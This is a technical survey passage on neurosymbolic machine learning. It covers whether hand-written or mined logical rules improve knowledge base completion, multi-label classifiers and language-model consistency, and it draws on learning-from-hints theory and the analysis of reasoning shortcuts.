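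Leakage is a concern here too. Xu (2026), in *QORH*, points out that ULTRA's pretraining data include FB15k-237 and WN18RR, and that the main benchmarks for unseen entities and relations are splits of them, so a model may have seen some of the test information during pretraining. This overlap does not always give ULTRA an advantage, since the small graph network beat it on the WordNet benchmarks after training only on Freebase data.

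Xu also argues that linking relations in pairs loses information that a complete rule would keep. Suppose a knowledge base contains some paths where parentOf follows brotherOf, and others where teacherOf follows parentOf. A graph of relation pairs contains both links, whether or not any path runs through all three relations. QORH therefore mines whole path rules from the known facts and represents each rule as a single unit, with its relations in order. Xu reports better results than earlier methods on 24 benchmarks. All of them have unseen entities, and half also have unseen relations.

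The rules in QORH come from the target knowledge base itself, so its results show that explicit rules can still make graph models more accurate, but not that a person has to supply them. Sun and colleagues added mined rules to a graph network and tested it on a benchmark with entirely new entities. The gain was much smaller but statistically reliable, with MRR rising from 0.087 to 0.090.

"Zero-shot" also has a different meaning for these models. ULTRA has no training facts for a new relation, but it is given some of that relation's facts in the new knowledge base, and these determine where the relation sits in the graph. In Rocktäschel's zero-shot test, the relation had no facts anywhere, so it would have no links to other relations and ULTRA would have nothing to compute a useful vector from. A hand-written rule from "co-founder of" to company/founders would still supply the missing connection.

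## Do given rules improve classifiers and language models?

Many classifiers predict several labels at once, and rules can restrict which labels may occur together. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) built NeSySy to find out when such rules help. The program generates a constraint together with a dataset that obeys it. Real datasets usually come with one fixed, fairly simple set of rules, whereas NeSySy can make the constraint tighter or looser while keeping the rest of the task the same.

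### Tasks with an adjustable constraint

In the main experiments, each example has 10 numbers as input and 15 yes-or-no outputs. The constraint is a list of clauses such as "output 2, or not output 7, or output 11". Each clause involves three outputs and forbids one of the eight ways to set them. The clause-to-variable ratio is the number of clauses divided by the number of outputs, so a ratio of 2 means 30 clauses.

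NeSySy creates the labels by running each input through a neural network, then using a solver to change as few outputs as possible to satisfy the constraint. The learner must predict these corrected outputs for new inputs. The task is hardest at a ratio of about 2, because with fewer clauses the constraint has little effect, and with many more it leaves few possible answers. The number of distinct output combinations in 3,000 examples falls from about 75 at a ratio of 2 to about 15 at a ratio of 4.

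Buleshnyi and colleagues compared four methods:

- A plain network predicts each output separately and ignores the constraint.
- Exact repair takes the plain network's prediction and uses a solver to flip the fewest outputs needed to satisfy the constraint.
- A constraint layer called CCN+ adjusts the outputs one at a time, in a fixed order, so that they satisfy the constraint. Gradients pass through the layer, so the network trains with it in place.
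- A sequential model predicts the outputs one at a time, taking into account those it has already predicted. It never receives the constraint.

A prediction counts as correct only if all 15 outputs are right. Each result is an average over 25 runs, from five generated datasets with five training seeds each.

### How the gains change with more training data

At a ratio of 2, these were the gains in accuracy over the plain network, in percentage points with standard errors:

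| Training examples | Exact repair | Constraint layer | Sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +5.29 ± 0.88 | +0.82 ± 0.88 | +8.36 ± 3.38 |
| 400 | +6.14 ± 0.31 | +0.02 ± 1.18 | +9.40 ± 1.59 |
| 4,000 | +2.91 ± 0.26 | −0.59 ± 0.92 | +6.14 ± 0.29 |
| 8,000 | +2.40 ± 0.33 | −0.89 ± 0.86 | +4.82 ± 0.30 |
| 16,000 | +1.70 ± 0.34 | −1.31 ± 0.62 | +3.91 ± 0.46 |

Exact repair cannot lower this kind of accuracy, because all the true labels satisfy the constraint and any prediction that violates it is already wrong. In a separate comparison at the same ratio, the plain network violated the constraint in 10.5% of its predictions and repair gained 3.9 points, so repair found the right answer for a little over a third of the violations. The gain probably shrinks with more data because the plain network violates the constraint less often. It is also slightly smaller with 80 examples than with 400,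 perhaps because the nearest valid answer is seldom the right one when the original prediction is far off.

The constraint layer gave no clear gain at any size, and with 16,000 examples it seems to have done some harm. Buleshnyi and colleagues suspect this is because the layer corrects outputs one by one. An early adjustment can force later outputs to change, even if the network had predicted them correctly. A related layer for real-valued outputs also increased the prediction error, while exact repair reduced it.

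The sequential model gained the most at every size, although it was not given the constraint. At a ratio of 2 it violated the constraint in only 1.1% of its predictions, and at a ratio of 4 it never did. It can also learn which combinations occur in the data, whereas exact repair accepts any valid combination. Thirty random clauses leave several hundred of the 32,768 possible combinations valid, but only about 75 occurred in the 3,000 examples. The plain network treats the outputs as independent, so it is a weak baseline for judging what a constraint adds. However, the sequential model does not guarantee valid outputs as the solver does.

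### Learning from answers about hidden outputs

Rules can contribute more when the training data do not include the outputs themselves. In another set of experiments, Buleshnyi and colleagues trained their own version of DeepProbLog on data that showed only whether the hidden outputs satisfied a formula. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepProbLog as a probabilistic logic programming language that takes some of its probabilities from neural networks. In the version tested, a network gives a probability for each hidden output, and a circuit built from the formula combines them into the probability that the formula is true. The baseline was the same kind of network trained to predict directly whether the formula was true.

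DeepProbLog did better than the baseline at intermediate clause-to-variable ratios, but the two performed about equally when the constraints were very loose or very tight. When the function that produced the hidden outputs became more complex, the baseline got worse, while DeepProbLog's performance hardly changed. DeepProbLog was ahead with small networks, but deeper networks caught up without the formula, presumably because they could learn its structure from the examples.

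None of these experiments tested a rule loss, so they provide only indirect evidence about such losses. They do show that the value of a constraint depends on how much data is available and on what the network could have learned without the constraint.

### Satisfying the rules and getting the answer right

Suppose a network labels traffic lights, and a rule forbids a light from being both red and green. If the light is green, the answer "red" satisfies the rule but is wrong, while "red and green" breaks the rule but includes the correct label. Accuracy and consistency (the share of predictions that satisfy the rules) can therefore change independently. Either measure can also improve on examples like those in training without improving on new kinds of example, so generalisation is a separate question.

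Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, provide a direct test of a rule loss on 18 classification tasks. They trained each network with and without semantic loss, which penalises probability on outputs that violate the rules. They also tried a semantic probabilistic layer, which gives such outputs zero probability and so satisfies the rules every time. The table shows six of the tasks, with averages over five runs:

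| Task | F1, no rules | F1, rule loss | F1, rule layer | Consistency, no rules | Consistency, rule loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi rankings | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 6% | 88% |
| Sudoku | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 11% | 23% |
| Driving videos | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 65% | 81% |
| Paths on game maps | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 86% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 94% | 99% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 63% | 70% |

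The rule loss made the networks more consistent on nearly every task that left room for improvement, but it raised average F1 across all 18 tasks by only about 0.01. Most of that gain came from sudoku, where the scores varied a lot between runs. On the sushi task, the network learned to produce valid rankings, which raised consistency from 6% to 88%, but most of those rankings were wrong, and the share of single outputs that were correct fell from 76% to 72%.

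Guaranteeing consistency did not always improve accuracy either. The rule layer clearly improved results on the sushi rankings and the paths, which have many interdependent outputs, but scored far below the plain network on CIFAR-100. The comparison is not exact, because Bortolotti and colleagues sized the final layers to suit the rule layer and used the same size for the other networks.

Language models can also write these rules as formulas, so a person doesn't have to. Bortolotti and colleagues gave language models a detailed description of each task in plain English and asked them to write the constraint. Of the models whose formulas they used in training, the strongest was gpt-oss-120b. It wrote a formula equivalent to the expert's for 16 of the 18 tasks, and classifiers trained with its formulas performed about as well as those trained with the expert's. A smaller model wrote one formula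 that allowed only 2% of the valid outputs. Training with this formula as a rule loss lowered consistency with the correct rule from 66% to 43%, and F1 from 0.79 to 0.74. On the game-map paths, two language models wrote formulas that were too loose, but training with these formulas still raised consistency slightly. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that the labelled examples probably helped by teaching the network which outputs to avoid.

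### Hand-written requirements for driving videos

The driving task in that comparison comes from *ROAD-R*, a dataset that Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) built from 22 videos of about eight minutes each. A network has to find each road user or traffic light and choose among 41 labels for what it is, what it is doing and where it is. The team wrote 243 requirements by hand and kept only those that every labelled example satisfied. Most forbid two labels from occurring together, and others are rules such as "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". Together, the requirements allow about five million of the 2.2 trillion possible label combinations.

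Six networks trained without the requirements broke at least one of them in more than 90% of their predictions. The more accurate networks were not reliably more consistent. Giunchiglia and colleagues then added a rule loss, using each of the three standard fuzzy truth functions, and separately tried correcting the outputs after training. One form of correction changed as few labels as possible. The other made it cheaper to change labels that the network usually predicts badly or was unsure about. The scores are mean average precision on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged here over the six networks:

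| Method | Average score | Networks that improved |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 29.57 | |
| Rule loss, Gödel | 29.59 | 4 of 6 |
| Rule loss, product | 29.78 | 3 of 6 |
| Rule loss, Łukasiewicz | 30.25 | 4 of 6 |
| Correction, fewest changes | 29.30 | 0 of 6 |
| Correction, weighted | 29.64 | 5 of 6 |
| Łukasiewicz loss and weighted correction | 30.35 | 5 of 6 |

The rule losses improved the scores a little but did not significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke a requirement. The sushi rankings showed the opposite pattern. Weighted correction removed every violation but barely changed the score.

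Correcting predictions with the fewest possible changes lowered the scores of all six networks in ROAD-R, although the same idea worked well in NeSySy. This is probably because the two studies score predictions differently. NeSySy gives no credit for a partly correct prediction, so correcting one that breaks the rules cannot lower its score. ROAD-R scores each label separately, so changing a correct label can lower the score. For example, if a network gives "red" a confidence of 0.9 and "green" 0.55, and the rules forbid having both, removing either label takes one change, so a method that only counts changes could remove "red".

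Even the modest gains in the table may be overstated. For each network, Giunchiglia and colleagues reported results for the best of three weights for the rule loss and the best of nine thresholds for correction. They conclude that it is always possible to improve a network's performance while satisfying the requirements, but with nine methods, each with several settings, at least one is likely to beat the baseline by chance.

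### Fewer labels on the same videos

A later study of ROAD-R varied the amount of labelled data. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, first had to make the rule loss fit in memory. The network considers tens of thousands of candidate boxes in each frame, and they estimated that the usual implementation, which stores a value for every combination of box, rule and label, would need more than 100 gigabytes. Most rules mention only two labels, so they processed only the labels in each rule and needed less than 25. They then trained one of the six networks with all 243 requirements:

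| Share of labels used | No rules | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.49 | 26.34 | 26.24 | 24.53 |
| 20% | 26.81 | 30.76 | 29.13 | 26.96 |
| 50% | 31.56 | 32.71 | 34.07 | 31.66 |
| 75% | 33.57 | 34.39 | 33.89 | 34.06 |
| 100% | 33.39 | 32.16 | 34.42 | 33.34 |

The largest gain came from the Gödel loss with 20% of the labels, which brought the score close to that of a plain network trained on 50%. With all the labels, only the Łukasiewicz loss still helped. The product formula, which did well in the handwritten digit experiments, made almost no difference except with 75% of the labels.

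Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here. The plain network scored slightly higher with 75% of the labels than with all of them, although its training schedule also differed. Stoian and colleagues also reported the score from the best point in training, which they chose using the evaluation videos. The gains of two to four points with few labels are harder to attribute to noise. With 10% of the data labelled, applying the rule loss to another 10% without labels as well raised the gain to as much as 2.75 points.

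### Training a language model not to contradict itself

Language models can also give contradictory answers. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, found that Meta's Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. They fine-tuned smaller models with semantic loss and called the results LoCo-LMs.

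The method asks the model a question such as "Is an albatross a bird?" and takes the probability of a word such as "yes" as the probability that the fact is true. It does the same for the other facts in a rule, then applies semantic loss to these probabilities. The rules came from BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts and general implications such as "if something is a bird, it can fly". Calanzone and colleagues applied the implications to particular animals and objects, so each training rule was ground, meaning it contained no variables.

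In one version of the loss, the rule includes the recorded truth value of its body. If "an albatross is a bird" is recorded as true, the rule is satisfied only if "an albatross can fly" is also true. The loss is then the same as in ordinary training on both facts. For rules like this one, the method is much like using a rule engine to add the implied facts to the training data. The comparison doesn't include this simple baseline.

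Calanzone and colleagues first trained Macaw, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, on facts about seven entities. They tested it on 12,636 facts about 85 entities. "Body facts" here are the training facts that appear in the body of at least one rule, which excludes those that appear only as conclusions.

| Training | Facts (F1) | Implications satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 83% |
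| None, answers corrected by a solver | 0.91 | 91% |
| Body facts, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.03 | 72% |
| Body facts, with rule loss | 0.96 | 99% |
| 5% of all facts, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 82% |
| 5% of all facts, with rule loss | 0.81 | 92% |
| 10% of all facts, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.91 | 90% |
| 10% of all facts, with rule loss | 0.89 | 93% |
| 75% of all facts, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.97 | 98% |
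| 75% of all facts, with rule loss | 0.95 | 98% |

The benefit extended to entities outside the training set, but the largest contrast, 0.96 against 0.03, is due more to the baseline than to the rules. About 90% of the facts in the data are false, and the baseline had learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. With 5% of all the facts, the rules improved both consistency and accuracy. With 10%, they made the answers more consistent but slightly less accurate, and with 75% they improved neither.

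### Which rules the model learned

The same team then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with different sets of rules and tested it on facts that appear only as conclusions. "Negations" is the share of statements for which the model reversed its answer when the statement was negated. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, here from Wikipedia, so lower is better.

| Training | Facts (F1) | Implications satisfied | Negations | Perplexity |
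|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 45% | 34% | 52.3 |
| None, with examples in the prompt | 0.53 | 70% | 35% | 52.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 42% | 10% | 116.9 |
| Negation rule | 0.22 | 50% | 48% | 62.2 |
| Implication rules | 0.98 | 98% | 1% | 67.2 |
| Both kinds of rule | 0.75 | 79% | 82% | 62.2 |

A model trained on implications alone scored almost perfectly on facts, but it gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. A model that answered "yes" to every question would also satisfy every implication and fail every negation test. Implication scores are therefore weak evidence of logical consistency unless the negation score is also high. Training on the negation rule alone made the model more consistent but slightly less accurate.

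Training on both kinds of rule gave the best overall balance, with an average over all the measures of 0.80, compared with 0.55 for the untrained Llama 2 70B. The model was somewhat less accurate on facts than one trained on implications alone. Ordinary fine-tuning was again a weak baseline, scoring below the untrained model even though its training data, as Calanzone and colleagues describe them, included the test facts.

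Training with the rule loss raised perplexity from 52.3 to between 62 and 67, although Calanzone and colleagues say it did not harm fluency. The increase is moderate, and much smaller than that from ordinary fine-tuning. For a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, they report that training with both kinds of rule left perplexity unchanged and raised F1 from 0.45 to 0.73.

### Transfer to other collections of facts

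Calanzone and colleagues also tested whether the effect extends beyond a single collection of facts. They trained Llama 2 7B on 1,227 rules about six general concepts, such as "dog" and "boat", from the knowledge base ConceptNet, then asked it about 432 more specific concepts that should inherit the same properties. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.72, and the share of implications satisfied rose from 41% to 80%. But the test facts were all true, so a general tendency to answer "yes" would also have raised both scores. Consistency on reversed implications ("if it is not an animal, it is not a dog") fell from 84% to 59%, which fits that explanation. However, a tendency to answer "yes" would not explain why negation consistency rose from 26% to 42%, so the model probably learned some of the inherited properties as well.

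The other test used EntailmentBank, which contains 302 chains of reasoning in ordinary sentences. One of them derives that melting ice keeps its mass from the facts that melting is a phase change and that phase changes do not alter mass. The test used the models from the BeliefBank experiments without further training. Those trained on implications, with or without the negation rule, broke fewer steps in the longer chains than the original Llama 2, but training on negation alone did not help. Every statement in these chains is also true, and the test did not include negations, so the improvement could come from better reasoning or from a greater tendency to agree.

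## Why a correct rule can help, do nothing or mislead

In the experiments so far, true rules raised accuracy in some cases, changed nothing in others and sometimes did harm. Learning theory explains much of this pattern. Yaser Abu-Mostafa's *Learning from hints in neural networks* (1990) is an early treatment. A hint is any fact known about the target function (the one the network should learn) apart from examples of it. *A Method for Learning from Hints* (Abu-Mostafa, 1992) defines a hint as a set of functions that includes the target. For example, the rule that marriage is symmetric corresponds to the set of all functions that give isMarriedTo(X, Y) and isMarriedTo(Y, X) the same value.

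The method measures how badly a network breaks each hint and minimises a weighted sum of these errors and the error on the training examples. For a network that approves credit cards, one hint might be that a higher salary should never lower an applicant's score. Training compares two made-up applicants who differ only in salary and penalises the network if it scores the higher-paid one lower. The rule losses in earlier sections have the same form.

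Ordinary regularisation, such as keeping a network's weights small, also restricts which functions the network can learn. But it can accidentally exclude the target function, which a true hint cannot do (Abu-Mostafa, 1994, *How Hints Affect Learning*).

### How many examples a true rule can save

Suppose a learner has $N$ candidate functions, including the target, and picks any candidate that agrees with all $m$ training examples. A candidate that is wrong in more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases agrees with $m$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that at least one such candidate survives is therefore at most $Ne^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

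$$m \ge \frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, 169 examples are enough for 2²⁰ candidates (about a million). If a true rule leaves only 2¹² candidates (4,096), 114 examples are enough. The rule removes 99.6% of the candidates but saves only a third of the examples, because the formula depends on the logarithm of $N$. Halving the number of candidates saves about seven examples.

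This bound is only a guide for neural networks. A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ settings, for which the formula gives more than 220 million examples. Networks often need far fewer, because gradient descent favours some of the functions that fit the data, while the bound has to hold even for the worst of them. A rule loss also discourages functions that break the rule but does not remove them. The bound also assumes that test cases come from the same source as the training examples.

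*Hints and the VC Dimension* (Abu-Mostafa, 1993) replaces the number of candidates with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. This works for infinitely many candidates, but it still describes the worst case. The paper also defines a VC dimension for the hint, which estimates how many examples of the hint a network needs to learn it. These examples are easy to obtain because nobody has to label them. *Invariance hints and the VC dimension* (Fyfe, 1992) reports simple simulations in which such examples helped a network learn.

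A rule might also help just by adding something to the training, whatever its content. Abu-Mostafa (1995) tested this with networks that forecast the dollar's exchange rate against four currencies. The rule, called a hint, was a symmetry between the two currencies in each market. If a pattern in the dollar's price history predicts a rise in the dollar, the same pattern in the other currency's history should predict a rise in that currency. This hint increased trading profits in all four markets. A hint made of random information performed about the same as no hint, and a deliberately false one quickly made performance worse.

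### When a true rule adds nothing

A rule can reduce the number of training examples needed only by excluding functions that training might otherwise have chosen. Suppose a knowledge base records, for every pair of people, whether one is the other's father and whether one is the other's parent. Any function that fits all these facts already obeys the rule that every father is a parent, so adding the rule excludes none of these functions.

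More often, some functions fit the data but break the rule, and training seldom arrives at them. If only one training run in a thousand would end at such a function, excluding these functions can improve only that one run, even if they make up most of the functions that fit the data. This is one reason the gains in earlier sections shrank as the training data grew.

Whether a rule helps depends on the learner as well as the rule. The "A but B" rule helped a classifier with word2vec vectors but made no significant difference with ELMo, which had apparently already learned it. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, say that useful knowledge must agree with the data and add something a network cannot easily learn from them. They add that no general conditions ensure this.

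### Rules with exceptions

A false rule can exclude the target, and more data cannot then restore it. Rules with exceptions have the same problem if a system applies them strictly. In the Countries experiments, one rule was that neighbouring countries share a region. Greece is in Europe and borders Turkey, which the United Nations groups with Asia. A rule engine would conclude that Turkey is in Europe, then that Syria is, and eventually, by following shared borders, that South Africa is too. If another rule allows each country only one region, the rules contradict the recorded facts.

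A weighted rule treats each neighbour as evidence. Turkey has six neighbours in Asia and two in Europe, so the evidence favours Asia, the right answer. The rule still favours the wrong answer for Papua New Guinea, which belongs to Oceania, because its only land neighbour is Indonesia, in Asia. Other evidence about Papua New Guinea can outweigh a weighted rule, but not a strict one. However, misleading evidence can also outweigh a weighted rule where the rule is right.

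### Penalising violations or correcting predictions

Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, compare two ways of using a rule in a classifier that chooses one label for each input. The rule forbids certain labels for certain inputs. Their theory depends on two quantities:

- The classifier's violation is the average probability that it gives to forbidden labels.
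- The noise rate is how often the rule forbids the correct label. It is zero for a rule without exceptions.

One way to use the rule is to add $\rho$ times the violation to the training loss. Measuring the violation requires only unlabelled inputs. The penalty confines training to classifiers that nearly satisfy the rule, and having fewer candidates narrows the gap between training error and test error.

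Penalising violations of a rule can bias training even if the rule has no exceptions. Suppose a model can represent only two classifiers. One has an error of 0.10 and a violation of 0.08, and the other has an error of 0.15 and no violation. With $\rho=1$, the sums of error and weighted violation are 0.18 and 0.15, so training chooses the less accurate classifier. Wang and colleagues prove that the added error is at most $\rho$ times the difference between the violation of the most accurate classifier and the lowest violation that the model can reach, so there is no added error if the most accurate classifier also has the lowest violation.

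The alternative is to train without the rule and correct the predictions afterwards. The correction multiplies the probability of each forbidden label by $e^{-\mu}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. An infinite $\mu$ makes the rule strict. Some positive $\mu$ lowers the cross-entropy loss if and only if the classifier's violation is greater than the noise rate.

Suppose the rule forbids the correct label in 10% of cases, and the classifier gives forbidden labels an average probability of 30%. By the formula of Wang and colleagues, dividing the forbidden probabilities by three and then rescaling lowers the average loss by at least 0.09. The formula no longer guarantees an improvement once the forbidden probabilities are divided by about 17. A strict rule sets them to zero, so the loss becomes infinite if the rule has any exceptions. If it has none, strict correction never increases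 the loss and is the best choice.

If a system corrects its outputs with a strict, exception-free rule during both training and prediction, the training objective favours classifiers whose mistakes fall on forbidden labels, because the correction will remove those mistakes. A penalty on violations steers training away from the same classifiers. Combining the two methods can offset the penalty's bias, but once the correction removes every violation, the penalty no longer narrows the set of candidate classifiers. If the rule has exceptions, a heavy penalty can also leave the correction nothing to improve. With a noise rate of 10% and a model that can reach zero violation, this happens whenever the penalty weight $\rho$ is at least 10.

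So a penalty is suitable if the model's most accurate classifier nearly obeys the rule, and correction if the true labels nearly obey it. The theorems cover classifiers with one label per input, so they do not apply directly to the driving videos in ROAD-R, where correcting predictions by changing as few labels as possible lowered the scores even though every true label obeyed the rules.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

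Some systems use a network to recognise concepts in an input and then use rules to work out the label. The training data often contain only the labels. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a tutorial, gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise may go. Suppose a network confuses the two concepts:

| In the image | Correct concepts | Swapped concepts | Action from either |
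|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | neither | go |
| Red light | red light | pedestrian | stop |
| Pedestrian | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Both | both | both | stop |

The swapped network follows the rule and gets every action right, even if the training data contain every combination. This is called a reasoning shortcut. The network applies the rule to every image, unlike one that satisfies a rule by making the rule's body false.

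The swap becomes dangerous when someone uses the concepts for another task. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. With the swapped concepts, it would drive on when a pedestrian was in the road. High accuracy on new examples of the original task would not reveal this problem.

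In knowledge base completion, the recorded facts about each relation usually prevent two relations' vectors from being swapped. But if neither fatherOf nor motherOf had any recorded facts, the rules that fathers are parents and that mothers are parents would hold equally well with the two vectors swapped.

### When rules identify the intended concepts

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the loss and the network's design. They count shortcuts by listing every reassignment of the concepts that keeps all the training labels correct.

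Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give a small example with images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The network learns only that the first and last digits sum to 3, and that the middle two also sum to 3. If each image must get a different digit, eight readings fit, including 0, 2, 1, 3. There are several ways to reduce this number:

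- Marconato and colleagues suggest training on a second task with the same concepts, such as multiplication. The products here are 0 and 2, which leaves four readings. Multiplication, like addition, ignores the order of the digits, so it cannot tell 1, 2 from 2, 1.
- Labelling the second image as a 1 leaves two readings. (Takemura and colleagues say four, which is correct only if images may share a digit.)
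- A training example that adds the second image to itself, with the sum 2, has the same effect as that label.

Labelling the first image as well would leave only the correct reading. The tutorial gives a theorem that if no other reassignment fits, any model that predicts the labels as well as possible must have learned the intended concepts. The theorem assumes unlimited data and complete, correct rules. Each input must also show one definite combination of concepts, and each combination must have one label. A model that spreads its probability across combinations with different labels must also become less confident in its answer, as happens with semantic loss and similar probabilistic methods. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the best model.

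Takemura and colleagues show that the rules cannot identify the concepts if swapping two of them turns one valid reading into another. The rules can also fail to identify the concepts when no such swap exists. Suppose three images show 0, 1 and 2, and the only rule is that each digit is one more than the digit before it, with 0 following 2. The readings 0, 1, 2; 1, 2, 0; and 2, 0, 1 all fit, but no swap of two digits turns one into another. Checking a set of rules for shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

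### Networks that treat concepts as independent

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained a network on pairs of handwritten 0s and 1s, with labels that said only whether the digits differed. All 20 runs learned to predict the label, but 11 of them read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

The data favours neither reading, so for a pair of different digits a model should give a probability of 0.5 to "0, 1" and 0.5 to "1, 0". A network that treats the digits as independent cannot do this. If it gives each digit an even chance of being 0 or 1, all four combinations get 0.25, and its prediction of the label is no better than a guess. To predict the label well, it has to put most of its probability on one reading, and it is just as confident when that reading is wrong. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that independent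 outputs can express the right uncertainty only in very limited cases, such as when the label determines one concept and contains no information about the other.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) objects that independence is a choice made in particular models, not a limit of the whole field. In DeepProbLog, for example, the rules can make two concepts depend on a shared cause. Van Krieken and colleagues accept that programs with such rules avoid the problem, but point out that the programs supplied with standard benchmarks lack these dependencies.

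They also tested networks without independent outputs. One gives a probability to each pair of digits, and another predicts the second digit given the first. A loss from earlier work, called "uniform" below, trains a network to spread its probability equally over all readings that fit the label. Calibration error measures the gap between a network's confidence in its concepts and its accuracy. In the comparison task, the label indicates whether at least one digit is a 0, which is enough to identify the digits.

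| Network and loss | Shortcut task: labels correct | Shortcut task: calibration error | Comparison task: concepts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, semantic loss | 99.8% | 55.0 | 99.9% |
| Pairs, semantic loss | 99.7% | 45.0 | 69.3% |
| Pairs, uniform loss | 99.7% | 6.6 | 75.7% |
| One digit at a time, semantic loss | 99.9% | 55.0 | 99.9% |
| One digit at a time, uniform loss | 99.9% | 10.2 | 88.8% |

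The uniform loss made the networks' predictions reflect the uncertainty about ambiguous digits much better. But it lowered the accuracy of the network that predicts one digit at a time on the task with unambiguous digits. No combination of loss and network in the table was best on both tasks, so someone choosing a loss needs to know whether the rules leave any ambiguity.

*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) lists two other ways to express this uncertainty: training several different networks and combining them, or using a model that can represent dependencies between concepts. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) takes the second approach and suggests asking people to label the concepts the model is uncertain about.

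### How a true rule can push training the wrong way

A shortcut fits the training labels as well as the intended solution does, so *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) argues that standard gradient training has no mechanism for escaping it. A correct rule can even push a network towards a shortcut.

Take a pair of images that show a 1 and a 0, labelled "different". Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the network gives to the first and second image being a 1. With independent outputs, the probability of the label is

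$$P=p(1-q)+(1-p)q,$$

and the loss is $-\ln P$. The loss is zero at the correct solution, $p=1$ and $q=0$, and also at the swapped one, $p=0$ and $q=1$. Any path between them has to cross a point where $p=q$. There, $P$ is at most 0.5 and the loss is at least 0.69, so gradient descent cannot move from one solution to the other without first increasing the loss. Van Krieken and colleagues had proved in 2024 that independent outputs usually separate the best solutions in this way.

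Suppose training starts at $p=0.4$ and $q=0.6$. The slope of $P$ is $1-2q=-0.2$ with respect to $p$ and $1-2p=0.2$ with respect to $q$, so gradient descent lowers $p$ and raises $q$, moving away from the correct solution. The rule and the label are both correct, but the network's small initial error determines which solution it reaches.

One concept label can prevent this. If someone labels the first image as a 1, the extra loss $-\ln p$ pushes $p$ up with a force of 2.5, while the rule pushes it down with a force of only 0.38. Once $p$ passes 0.5, the rule starts to lower $q$, which helps the network read the second image correctly even though that image has no label.

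According to van Krieken and colleagues, concept labels are the most reliable way to find the intended concepts, but they are expensive, and the number needed depends on the rules. Takemura and colleagues show that in favourable cases a logarithmic number of labels is enough, because each one eliminates a large share of the remaining readings. In the worst case, people have to label every ambiguous concept.
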